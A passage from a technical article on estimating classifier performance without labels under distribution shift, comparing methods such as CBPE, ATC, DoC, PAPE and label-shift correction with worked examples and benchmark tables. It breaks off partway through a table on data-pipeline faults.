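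The intervals also assume that errors are independent. If a badly adjusted scanner spoils a whole morning's images, many answers go wrong together, and accuracy varies more from window to window than the formula implies. Kivimäki and colleagues mention that the intervals also leave out possible errors in the calibration labels and the uncertainty in the calibrated scores, which are estimated from a limited sample.

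Elder and colleagues put an interval around the estimated accuracy to try to account for the estimator's own error. They create artificial shifts in labelled datasets by sampling some kinds of case more often than others, and record the error in the estimated accuracy under each shift. A second model learns to predict the size of this error, which sets the width of the interval. They tested this model on each of 15 public tabular datasets after training it on the others, and it beat all four simpler methods they compared it with. Its most useful inputs came from classifiers trained to distinguish the new cases from the old ones.

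These intervals reflect uncertainty better than ones that assume perfect calibration, but they account only for the kinds of error that occurred in the simulations. Elder and colleagues simulated only covariate shift, so the true value could still fall far outside the interval under concept shift.

### From errors to cost

The estimated table of errors also gives an estimate of cost. NannyML's *Business Value Estimation and Calculation* describes the method, which is to multiply the expected number in each cell by the value of that outcome and add up the results. Correct decisions can have a value too, but suppose here that they cost nothing, a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. The ten cases then have an expected cost of

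0.9 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 9.75

Nearly all of this comes from misses, so answering "yes" more often should be cheaper. For a case with score s, a "no" costs 10s on average, because the case is positive with probability s. A "yes" costs 1 − s. "Yes" is cheaper when 1 − s < 10s, which means s > 1/11, or about 0.09. In general, the best threshold is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

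The operator can compare thresholds using the scores already in the log.

| "Yes" from a score of | Expected false alarms | Expected misses | Expected cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 9.75 | 0.835 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 6.35 | 0.815 |
| 0.15 | 2.15 | 0.3 | 5.15 | 0.755 |
| 1/11 | 3.95 | 0.1 | 4.95 | 0.595 |
| 0 (always "yes") | 5.85 | 0 | 5.85 | 0.415 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 1/11 roughly halves the expected cost, while accuracy falls from 0.835 to 0.595. An operator who watched only accuracy would think the model had become much worse.

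The choice of threshold depends on calibration near the threshold, which can be poor even when average calibration is good. Suppose 1,000 cases have the same ten scores in equal numbers, so that 200 cases score 0.1 and another 200 score 0.05. If the scores of these two groups are swapped, so that 5% of the first group and 10% of the second are positive, positives are still as common overall as the scores imply, and the mistake adds only 0.02 to the expected calibration error.

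At a threshold of 0.5, the model answers "no" for both groups, so the two errors cancel and the estimated cost of 975 is correct. At a threshold of 1/11, the model answers "yes" to the 200 cases that are less likely to be positive and "no" to the 200 that are more likely. The estimated cost is 495, but the actual cost is 605 on average. Swapping the answers for the two groups would reduce the actual average cost to 495.

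A calibration error far from the threshold matters less for the decision. If only 85% of the cases with a score of 0.95 were positive, "yes" would still have a much lower expected cost than "no", and the cost for 1,000 cases would be only 10 higher than estimated. Developers who know the costs should therefore check calibration among reference cases with scores close to the threshold. This takes a fair number of labels. If 10% of a group is positive, the observed share in a sample of 200 has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the sample is barely large enough to distinguish 10% from 5%.

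### Tests on simulated shifts

Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) tested AC under covariate shift on artificial data with two features. They trained seven kinds of classifier, calibrated them with isotonic regression, and raised the share of hard cases in steps from 20% to 60%. At each step, they estimated accuracy on 1,000 windows of 500 cases.

When a straight line separated the two classes best, AC's average error was between 1.0 and 2.9 points for every model and level of shift. Chance alone would produce an error of about one point in a window of this size. When the best boundary was curved, AC did about as well on the five more flexible models, with errors of 0.9 to 1.5 points.

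Two simpler models failed badly on the curved boundary. Before the shift, calibrated logistic regression had an accuracy of 80.1% and a calibration error of 0.1%. After the largest shift, its accuracy was 51.8%, its calibration error was 27.2%, and AC was wrong by 26.8 points. Naive Bayes ended with an error of 15.4 points. The calibration check before deployment would not have revealed this problem, but the more flexible models were about 11 points more accurate on the same reference data, which could have served as a warning.

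AC's error closely followed the calibration error after the shift. When the scores had gone through a calibration map, the correlation across models and levels of shift was 0.98 with the straight boundary and 0.99 with the curved one. Two other estimators, ATC and DoC, did better than AC in some cases, and no method was best in every case.

Kivimäki and colleagues ran a similar simulation for CBPE in 2025, with between 2 and 1,000 features. The shift lowered real accuracy by 7 to 16 points. The average estimation error was at most about 2 points for accuracy and up to 5 points for precision.

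### Tests on real datasets

The 2025 paper also tested CBPE on eight real datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data. Each dataset has one part that is like the training data and another that differs from it. The researchers trained one model per dataset with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and drew 1,000 windows of 500 cases from each part. On data like the training data, the average error in estimating accuracy was never more than 0.41 percentage points. The next table gives the results on the shifted data, with accuracy and calibration error in per cent and estimation errors in percentage points.

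| Dataset | Accuracy before shift | Accuracy after shift | Calibration error after shift | Error for accuracy | Error for precision | Error for recall | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 94.2 | 58.6 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 26.2 |
| Hypertension | 67.0 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Income | 83.1 | 81.3 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Hospital Readmission | 66.6 | 62.5 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
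| Diabetes | 87.7 | 83.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| College Scorecard | 95.7 | 87.9 | 3.5 | <0.1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Food Stamps | 84.9 | 82.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Unemployment | 97.3 | 96.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The paper calls these figures mean absolute errors, but a companion table contains negative values. The figures are therefore probably averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the error in a single window would usually be larger.

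The method worked best on College Scorecard, a dataset about American colleges. Accuracy fell by nearly eight points, and the average estimate was within a tenth of a point of the true value. Estimates for single windows varied by about 1.2 points either way (two standard deviations). The scores were not well calibrated after the shift, so errors in opposite directions must have cancelled. They did not cancel for precision, where the estimate was off by 2.8 points.

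On ASSISTments, records of pupils' answers on an online tutoring platform, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6% and the estimate was wrong by 31.6 points. NannyML's *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* explains that with a threshold of 0.5 the method can never estimate accuracy below 50%, because every prediction then has a confidence of at least 0.5. The estimate must therefore have been too high, since an estimate 31.6 points too low would have been 27%. It averaged about 90%, so an operator would have seen a drop of about four points when the real drop was nearly 36.

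Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that CBPE's errors are fairly small in most cases. That is true in percentage points, but an operator mainly wants to know how much accuracy has changed. Their minimum standard for a useful estimator, set in their 2024 paper, is that its average error should be smaller than the real change in accuracy. CBPE meets this standard on all eight datasets, but on five of them its error was more than two-thirds as large as the fall in accuracy. On Hypertension, accuracy fell by 6.6 points and the estimate was off by 6.2, so assuming no change would have been almost as accurate.

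Some of these failures may be due to concept shift, which CBPE cannot handle, but TableShift does not specify what kind of shift each dataset contains. CBPE also does not correct for a change in the mix of inputs. Białek and colleagues designed PAPE to do that.

An F1 estimate can be accurate even when the precision and recall estimates are wrong. On Hypertension, the F1 estimate was nearly perfect, although the precision estimate was off by 11.4 points and the recall estimate by 6.4. Positive cases had risen from 40% to 58%, so the model's "yes" answers were right more often than their scores implied, and more of its "no" answers were wrong. The figures are consistent with a precision estimate that was too low and a recall estimate that was too high, errors that cancel in F1. Operators should check the precision and recall estimates as well as F1.

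Across the 16 tests, the correlation between calibration error and estimation error was 0.96 for accuracy, 0.98 for precision, 0.87 for F1 and only 0.20 for recall. The recall correlation is low partly because of ASSISTments, where the model was terribly calibrated but answered "yes" to most cases and missed almost no positives, which made recall easy to estimate. The high correlation for accuracy depends partly on the two worst cases, the shifted parts of ASSISTments and Hypertension. Without them it falls to about 0.68, which suggests that calibration error is a good predictor of large estimation failures but a weaker predictor of small differences.

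### Independent evidence from X-rays, and a test on quasars

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public chest X-ray collections, then tested each classifier on new images from its own collection and on images from the other two. All the methods compared, including CBPE, estimated accuracy to within about 0.7 points on average for images from the same collection. The average error was about 5 points for images from the other collections.

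CBPE did much worse on recall than on accuracy, and it "failed dramatically" on precision and F1. Flühmann and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. They had tried temperature scaling, both with a single temperature and with one per class, but found no clear improvement and left calibration out of the main comparison. Their result is therefore a good reason for caution when applying CBPE to a network's raw scores, but it does not show how the method would have done with effective calibration.

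Another test simulated label shift by varying the share of positive X-rays from 5% to 95%. The share in the original collection was 38%. CBPE was accurate only where calibration error stayed low.

Estimates from confidence were more successful in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources*, where Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues (2022) trained three models to pick out quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, from the measured brightness of objects in different colours. The training objects came from one part of the sky. F1 was about 0.8 over most of the sky but fell to about 0.2 where stars of the Milky Way crowd the view. The CBPE estimates fell with it, and over all windows they differed from the true F1 by an average of 11% to 12% of its value.

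Several of the researchers worked for NannyML, which develops CBPE, but the dataset and code are public. CBPE needs calibrated scores and a stable relation between inputs and labels. Here the scores had gone through isotonic calibration, and the relation between an object's colours and its type presumably stays much the same across the sky. A hospital that moves to new scanners may meet neither condition.

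### Choosing the window size

Estimates from a small window are noisy, but a large window is slower to show a change. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 halfway through a window, even a perfect estimate for the whole window is 0.8.

NannyML's *Chunking data* offers a simple rule. The operator chooses an acceptable standard error for accuracy and divides the variance of correctness by its square:

n = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (standard error)²

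A standard error of 0.02 requires 625 cases for a model that is right about half the time and 225 for a model with an accuracy of 0.9, though the library never suggests fewer than 300. The formula describes how much measured accuracy varies between samples, so it is a starting point for choosing a sample size for AC but does not protect against miscalibration.

Precision and recall usually need larger windows than accuracy does. Precision is estimated from the "yes" answers alone. By the same formula, an operator needs about 400 of them to estimate a precision of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.02. If a fraud model flags 2% of payments, it takes about 20,000 payments to get 400 flags, or 20 days for a company that handles 1,000 payments a day.

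On the Unemployment dataset, the window was too small to estimate some metrics reliably. Only 3.4% of cases were positive before the shift, so a window of 500 contained about 17 positives on average. Two standard deviations of the error came to 0.7 points for accuracy but 17 to 19 points for precision, recall and F1. The average errors for these metrics were at most 2 points, but an operator looking at one window at a time would have learned very little about them.

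Some metrics may be undefined in very small windows. According to NannyML's *Chunking Considerations*, a window without any positive cases can make a metric impossible to calculate, and the software then returns an empty value. The code that Kivimäki and colleagues used for CBPE sets an undefined recall to zero instead. On a monitoring chart, that zero would look like a complete failure of the model, so operators should check which convention their software follows.

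An operator can also use two window sizes at once, such as 500 cases for accuracy and 20,000 for precision. The short window shows a large fall in confidence early, and the long one gives a usable estimate of how many alarms are false.

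## Adjusting the estimate when the data have changed

A model calibrated on the reference data may become overconfident in deployment, so that its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct the estimate without labels. No method works for every shift, so each correction depends on something staying the same, such as the size of the model's overconfidence or the chance of each label for a given input. To choose between them, an operator has to know what each one depends on and judge whether that will stay the same.

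### Three estimates from one log

Suppose a model was right on 80% of its reference cases, with an average confidence of 0.88. In deployment, its average confidence falls to 0.83. AC therefore estimates its accuracy at 83%, which is higher than its accuracy on the reference data, even though the model has become less confident.

Difference of confidences (DoC) avoids this by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the reference accuracy:

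0.80 − (0.88 − 0.83) = 0.75

This is correct if the model is still overconfident by eight points. If developers have calibrated the scores, so that average confidence equals accuracy on the reference data, DoC and AC give the same estimate.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts cases instead of averaging scores:

1. On the reference data, find the threshold that makes the share of cases below it equal to the error rate. Here, 20% of the cases must fall below it.
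2. In deployment, find the share of cases below the same threshold. Suppose it is 29%.
3. Take that share as the new error rate, which gives an accuracy of 0.71.

| Method | Estimate | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.83 | Average confidence equals accuracy in deployment |
| DoC | 0.75 | The model is as overconfident as it was on the reference data |
| ATC | 0.71 | The share of cases below the threshold still equals the error rate |

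The log doesn't show which estimate is closest. Averaging the three wouldn't help either, because the result would be correct only by luck.

DoC is closer to the true accuracy than AC whenever more than half of the model's original overconfidence remains, which in this example means a true accuracy below 0.79. Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) state that DoC can improve on AC only if the miscalibration grows, but that condition is too strict. If the true accuracy were 0.77, overconfidence would have shrunk from eight points to six, yet AC would be off by six points and DoC by only two.

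Guillory and colleagues, who proposed DoC in 2021, also used a version that estimates how much accuracy falls when confidence falls. Developers make several artificially shifted copies of their labelled data, record the changes in confidence and accuracy on each, and fit a line to those changes. If accuracy fell by two points for every point of lost confidence, the example's five-point fall in confidence would imply a ten-point fall in accuracy, to 0.70.

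The line is useful only if the real shift resembles the artificial ones. Garg and colleagues fitted one on altered photographs of the kinds of animal the model was trained on, then tested it on other kinds. It cut DoC's average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC's error was only 10.2 points without a fitted line.

### When ATC's threshold still works

ATC doesn't require every answer below the threshold to be wrong. The next table shows one way 1,000 reference cases could divide and two things that could happen in deployment.

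| Per 1,000 cases | Reference data | Deployment, same error rate on each side | Deployment, ATC correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold, right | 80 | 116 | 116 |
| Below threshold, wrong | 120 | 174 | 174 |
| Above threshold, right | 720 | 639 | 594 |
| Above threshold, wrong | 80 | 71 | 116 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.755 | 0.71 |

On the reference data, 80 right answers fall below the threshold and 80 wrong answers fall above it, so the two errors cancel out. ATC's estimate is correct in deployment only if the two counts are still equal there.

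In the middle column, the model's error rates are unchanged, at 60% below the threshold and 10% above it. More cases fall below the threshold, so accuracy drops to 0.755, but ATC's estimate is lower still, at 0.71. For that estimate to be correct, the error rate above the threshold would have to rise to about 16%. The method therefore suits models whose confident answers become less reliable when the data change, as often happens with deep networks, and it underestimates accuracy when the model stays calibrated.

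Kivimäki and colleagues saw this in a simulation where the confidence scores were calibrated by construction. They gradually replaced easy cases with harder ones until accuracy had fallen from 89.7% to 83.8%. AC's estimates were right on average throughout. ATC's estimates were too low, and the error grew as the shift increased.

Garg and colleagues describe a setting in which ATC does work. A model tells cows from camels partly by the animal's shape, which is always reliable, and partly by whether the background is grass or sand. It is right, with high confidence, about animals on their usual background, so all its errors and low-confidence answers come from animals on the wrong background. If such pictures become twice as common, the errors and low-confidence answers both double, and the threshold still gives the right error rate.

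Garg and colleagues prove that in such a setting ATC's estimate approaches the true accuracy as the data grow. The proof requires the reliable feature to keep the same spread of values for each class. If the most clear-cut shapes disappeared, ATC would overestimate accuracy.

ATC uses only the order of the confidence scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect its estimate, but ties can make the estimate very inaccurate. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among a few similar training cases, so it produces only a few distinct scores. In one of Kivimäki and colleagues' experiments, ATC misjudged such a classifier's accuracy by 22.4 points before any shift had occurred. In another, an isotonic calibration map raised ATC's error for logistic regression from 2.0 to 64.6 points, presumably because the map gave many cases the same score. Operators can catch this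 problem before deployment by checking that the share of reference cases above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on the full reference set.

### Reweighting the reference data with PAPE

Białek and colleagues designed Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) for covariate shift. PAPE fits a new calibration map for each monitoring window and gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones. The weight is a density ratio, meaning how many times more common an input is in deployment than in the reference data:

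w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_reference(x)

With many features, almost every input is unique, so nobody can find this ratio by counting. PAPE gets it from a classifier that tells old cases from new ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pool the inputs from the reference data and the window, and mark each case 0 if it comes from the reference data and 1 if it comes from the window.
2. Train a classifier to predict the mark. Its output h(x) is the probability that a case with input x comes from the window.
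3. Give each reference case the weight (n_reference / n_window) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)), where the n's are the numbers of cases.
4. Fit a calibration map to the reference scores and labels, using these weights.
5. Apply the map to the scores in the window, and add them up as in CBPE to estimate accuracy, precision, recall or cost.

In the bank example, every answer had a confidence of 0.8, but 90% were right for salaried applicants and 70% for the self-employed. The reference data contained 500 applicants from each group, and a later window contains 100 salaried and 900 self-employed applicants.

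For a salaried applicant, h = 100/600 and the weight is 0.2. For a self-employed applicant, h = 900/1,400 and the weight is 1.8. The weighted share of right answers is then

(500 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 500 × 1.8 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.72

The new map turns a confidence of 0.8 into 0.72, the true accuracy in the window. AC would still have given 0.80. The map serves only to estimate performance, so it can take any shape without affecting the model's decisions.

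A simpler method, importance weighting, applies the same weights to the reference cases and calculates their weighted accuracy directly, which also gives 0.72 here. But it relies on labels that are either 0 or 1, so chance has a large effect when a few cases have most of the weight. Białek and colleagues argue that PAPE's calibrated scores reduce some of this noise.

Neither method can make up for a shortage of reference cases. If only ten of the bank's 1,000 reference applicants were self-employed, each would have a weight of 90, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on their ten outcomes. Its standard error would be about 13 points. Density ratios are also harder to estimate when there are many features, so PAPE works best on tables with few columns.

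Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data. They took five yes/no prediction tasks in each of the 50 states and trained five kinds of model on data from 2015. They used data from 2016 as the reference and data from 2017 and 2018 as the deployment data, which they split into windows of 2,000 cases. After they removed small datasets and models that ranked cases worse than chance, 959 dataset-model pairs remained, with 36,557 windows.

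The results below are average errors, measured in standard errors of the metric. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. AUROC is the chance that a positive case scores higher than a negative one.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC with a fitted line | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
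| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE was best on every metric, but for accuracy its average advantage over CBPE was only about a tenth of a percentage point. Its advantage was greater when performance had changed a lot, which is when an operator most needs a good estimate. The test used people from the same state a year or two later, which is not a severe shift, so it shows more about routine monitoring than about a move to a new market.

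ATC did poorly on F1 because Białek and colleagues set its threshold so that the share of cases above it equalled the reference F1 score. F1 isn't a share of cases, so there is no reason for the two numbers to stay equal.

### Correcting for new label frequencies

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the input. The rule given by Garg and colleagues weights each reference case by the new frequency of its label divided by the old one. The old frequencies are in the reference data, but the operator has to work out the new ones from unlabelled cases.

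In the clinic example, half the reference patients had flu, and 90% of patients with flu had a fever, compared with 30% of the others. In the new log, 36% of patients have a fever, so the new share with flu, q, satisfies 0.3 + 0.6q = 0.36, which gives q = 0.10.

Each reference patient with flu therefore gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, and each patient without flu gets a weight of 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8. Of 1,000 reference patients, the 450 correct "flu" answers become 90, and the 350 correct "no flu" answers become 630, so the estimated accuracy is 0.72. The same weights correct the positive-class score p of each patient:

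new score = 0.2p / (0.2p + 1.8(1 − p))

For a patient with a fever, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.25. An operator can then apply CBPE to the corrected scores.

With more than two classes, there is one equation for each answer the model can give. The share of cases that receive answer i equals the sum, over all labels j, of the new frequency of label j times the chance that the model gives answer i to a case with label j. Solving the equations together gives the new frequencies.

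The correction is imprecise unless the answers differ clearly between labels. In a window of 500 patients, the share with a fever has a standard error of about two percentage points. To find q, the clinic divides by 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and 0.3, so the standard error of q is about 3.6 points. If 50% of patients with flu had a fever and 40% of the others did, the clinic would divide by 0.1 instead, and the standard error would exceed 20 points.

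The label-shift correction also gives a wrong estimate if the labels haven't shifted in this way. PAPE would estimate an accuracy of 0.83 from the same log. If feverish patients had gone to another clinic, PAPE's estimate would be right and the label-shift estimate would be 11 points too low.

### Separate corrections for each class

ATC and DoC estimate accuracy. To estimate precision and recall, Flühmann and colleagues apply them separately to "yes" and "no" answers and call the resulting methods CM-ATC and CM-DoC, where CM stands for confusion matrix.

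CM-ATC sets two confidence thresholds using the reference data. It chooses the first so that the share of "yes" answers above it equals precision, and the second so that the share of "no" answers above it equals negative predictive value, which is the share of "no" answers that are right. In deployment, the shares above these thresholds become the new estimates of precision and negative predictive value.

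Suppose a window contains 200 "yes" answers, 70% of them above the "yes" threshold, and 800 "no" answers, 96% of them above the "no" threshold. The estimates are 140 true positives, 60 false positives, 768 true negatives and 32 false negatives. Estimated precision is 0.70, and estimated recall is 140 / 172, or about 0.81. CM-DoC works the same way but adjusts each reference figure by the change in average confidence among the "yes" or "no" answers.

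MOVAL, a tool by Li and colleagues, extends this idea to any number of classes. Besides the class-by-class temperatures described earlier, it can give each predicted class its own DoC adjustment or ATC threshold. It can also combine several confidence scores, such as highest probability, entropy and energy, by calibrating each and averaging the resulting probabilities.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings across six tasks. Three were classification tasks, with 197 kinds of shift. Two of these used small photographs, and the most common class had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. The third used pictures of skin lesions from seven outside collections. The table gives average errors in percentage points across four methods: temperature scaling, DoC, ATC, and ATC after temperature scaling.

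| Metric | One correction for all classes | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Recall | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |
| F1 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| AUROC | 9.2 | 6.0 |

Separate corrections helped with every metric, but the average error for precision was 27 points, which makes the estimate useless for most purposes. The best of the four methods for estimating accuracy was ATC after temperature scaling, and separate corrections cut its error from 4.5 to 2.9 points. The full version, which combines several scores, had 43% less error than earlier methods in real-world classification and less than half their error in image segmentation.

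Many of the 6,572 settings are artificial corruptions of the same images, so the full set amounts to far fewer than 6,572 independent tests. In the two photograph tasks, only the training data were unbalanced. The reference data had plenty of cases from every class, which an operator with a truly rare class wouldn't have.

Li and colleagues describe the separate corrections as robust to label shift because they track each class on its own. When they tested on only the two rarest classes of one photograph dataset, the average error fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points, so the corrections helped but were far from robust. MOVAL groups cases by the model's answer, and label shift changes how often each answer is right. In the clinic, the precision of a "flu" answer fell from 0.75 to 0.25 while the scores stayed the same.

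### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In their chest X-ray study, Flühmann and colleagues compared CBPE with ATC, DoC and the two class-by-class versions. All the methods had larger errors on images from other collections, with the error for accuracy rising from about 0.7 points to five. CM-ATC performed best overall across the seven metrics they tested.

They also simulated covariate shift. They trained a model on X-rays, some of which had two white bars drawn on them. In 80% of the training images, the bars matched the diagnosis, meaning they were present with the disease or absent without it. The researchers then varied this share from 0% to 100% in test sets of 1,000 images.

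As the share fell, the model became less accurate. All the estimates fell too, but not far enough, because the model was overconfident about X-rays on which the bars were misleading. The ATC methods came closest, as expected when a model's confident answers have become less reliable.

Every method struggled when the share of patients with the disease changed (label shift). Applying ATC or DoC directly to recall worked well, but mainly because label shift doesn't change recall, so repeating the reference figure would have worked too. These direct versions failed on precision and F1. The class-by-class versions followed the changes in precision and F1 better, though still with large errors, but they did worse on recall because they wrongly estimated that it had changed. Unlike the label-shift correction, none of these methods estimates the new frequency of the disease.

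### Measuring the spread of predicted classes

A failing model may assign nearly all inputs to a few classes with high confidence. Average confidence doesn't show this, so some researchers also measure how widely the predictions are spread across classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 such measures and found that the nuclear norm worked best overall.

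To calculate it, write the model's class probabilities as a table P with one row for each of n cases and one column for each of k classes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, numbers that describe how much the table varies in each independent direction. Dividing by its largest possible value gives

score = (sum of singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

With four cases and two classes, the score is 1 if the model puts two cases in each class with full confidence. If it puts all four in the same class with full confidence, the score is 0.71, although average confidence is still 1. If it gives each class a probability of 0.5 for every case, the score is 0.5.

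To estimate accuracy from the score, developers have to calculate the score on several labelled datasets with different shifts and fit a line relating it to accuracy, as in the regression version of DoC. Deng and colleagues did this for image classifiers, using blurred, noisy or otherwise altered photographs. On average, a line based on the nuclear norm explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy between datasets, compared with 89.1% for ATC, 86.5% for DoC and 86.3% for AC. Several datasets of real photographs also fell close to the line.

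These percentages measure how well a fitted line works, so they don't show how far ATC's or DoC's estimates are from the true accuracy when no line is fitted. AC and DoC got nearly the same result because, for any one model, they differ only by a constant.

The nuclear norm is a poor choice when some classes are rare. If 10% of cases are positive, a yes/no classifier that gets every case right with full confidence scores only 0.89, because most of its answers are correctly "no". In Deng and colleagues' tests, the measure became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, and fraud and disease are usually much rarer than that. In the same tests, AC and DoC continued to track accuracy when the ratio fell below 0.4.

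### Why the rankings conflict

In 2022, Garg and colleagues found ATC better than AC and DoC on all their benchmarks. Li, Zhao and colleagues got more mixed results in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), where they tested the same methods on 18 image settings, using models saved at different stages of training. The table shows some of the results as average errors in percentage points.

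| Images | AC, 2022 | DoC, 2022 | ATC, 2022 | AC, 2026 | DoC, 2026 | ATC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The two papers agree closely on ImageNet but rank AC and ATC in opposite orders on handwritten digits. Calibration can explain most of the reversal. AC's error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the AC columns show how well calibrated the models were overall. The 2022 digit model's average confidence was off by about 15 points on the new digits, and ATC's estimate fell more steeply, which compensated for this. The 2026 models were off by only two points, so there was little to compensate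 for, and ATC's estimates were much worse than AC's. Calibration doesn't explain every result, since AC and ATC were both off by about 12 points on CIFAR-10 in 2026.

The type of model also matters. Kivimäki and colleagues used seven classifiers in their two-feature simulation, none of them neural networks. After isotonic calibration, when the best boundary between the classes was a straight line, the average error was 1.3 points for AC, 1.6 for DoC and 4.9 for ATC. When the best boundary was curved, the errors were 4.2 points for AC, 4.3 for DoC and 12.6 for ATC. Using raw scores in the curved case reduced ATC's error to 8.6 points, which was still worse than AC. ATC was more accurate than AC in a few cases. For example, with the straight boundary and the largest shift, ATC's error for a random forest was 1.9 points, compared with 2.9 for AC.

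Researchers have also disagreed about whether calibration helps. According to Kivimäki and colleagues, Guillory and colleagues found that temperature scaling made AC worse, whereas Garg and colleagues found that it nearly always helped. For example, temperature scaling cut AC's error on natural ImageNet shifts from 18.1 to 6.0 points. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that the models differed in calibration error, which the earlier studies hadn't reported. They recommend that every future comparison report calibration error before and after the shift.

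Comparisons can also differ in what they test. A measure that ranks datasets well may need a fitted line before it can estimate accuracy, and a method that works on 10,000 images may be noisy on 500. An average over many datasets can also hide large errors on some of them. In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC was off by about four points on familiar kinds of animal but by 11 to 14 points on kinds missing from the training data. It was still the best method for the missing kinds, but few operators could use an estimate with that much error.

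To handle unfamiliar images, Li, Zhao and colleagues draw on outside knowledge by combining the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose image model. They measure how well the original model agrees with the combination, then convert that agreement into an estimate using a threshold set on reference data, as in ATC. The average error over the 18 settings was 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC, 12.3 for AC and 12.7 for DoC. Replacing the general model's predictions with random ones still gave an average error of 8.1 points, so outside knowledge accounts for only part of the improvement. On handwritten digits the method was off by 12.4 points, far more than plain AC.

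### Choosing by the expected shift

Since the rankings depend on the model and the shift, an operator should start from what is likely to change.

| Expected change | Reasonable choice | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A new mix of groups, with scores calibrated within each group | AC, or CBPE for types of error | Calibration by group on the reference data |
| A new mix of inputs in a table with few columns | PAPE | Enough reference cases of the kinds that have become common |
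| New label frequencies | Label-shift correction | Answers that differ clearly between labels |
| Noisier images, and a network that becomes overconfident on them | ATC, or CM-ATC for precision and recall | Scores without many ties |
| Any change that leaves the model's overconfidence the same | DoC | Similar overconfidence in past datasets |
| Altered images in many equally common classes | Nuclear norm with a fitted line | Labelled datasets with similar shifts |
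| A change in the correct answer for the same input | None of these methods | Labels or other outside information |

Developers can test their choice of method before deployment if their labelled data cover several hospitals, years or groups of customers. They set aside one hospital, year or group, treat its data as unlabelled deployment data, and compare each method's estimate with the true result. They should include the estimate that assumes nothing has changed, because a complicated method that is no more accurate isn't worth using. The test should use windows of the size planned for monitoring and the metric that matters for the decision.

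If the operator can't tell which kind of shift has occurred, reporting the estimate under each plausible assumption is better than picking one. For the clinic, PAPE gives an accuracy of 0.83 and the label-shift correction gives 0.72. If the clinic needs an accuracy of at least 0.70, both estimates are high enough. If it needs 0.75, the decision depends on whether flu has become rarer, and the clinic should find that out before it relies on the model.

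## Monitoring for signs that the assumptions have failed

Every estimate described so far assumes that something has stayed the same since the developers labelled the reference data. Operators can't confirm this from the log, but they can sometimes use it to detect that the assumption has failed. They therefore run checks on each monitoring window and raise an alarm when a result is too unusual to put down to chance. Each check tests only some of the assumptions, so the others may have failed even when it raises no alarm.

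### Faults in the data pipeline

Operators should first check that the software still records the inputs in the same way, because a recording fault can look like a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. If customers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. If a step that joins two database tables fails and the software fills the gaps with zeros, recorded activity also falls, but customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

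The statistics here are simple ones, such as the share of missing or zero values in each column, the age of each table, and the number of records that break a known rule. A reasonable alarm rule is a fixed limit, such as the highest daily share of zeros in the reference period. These checks catch failed joins and stale tables but miss faults that produce plausible values, such as a sensor that reads slightly too high.

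The same paper simulated a change in behaviour, a failed join, and both together. It then estimated the model's F1 score by assuming no change, by importance weighting, and by optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs each new case with a similar reference case and assumes that the two have the same label. The table gives the average errors in F1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
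|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
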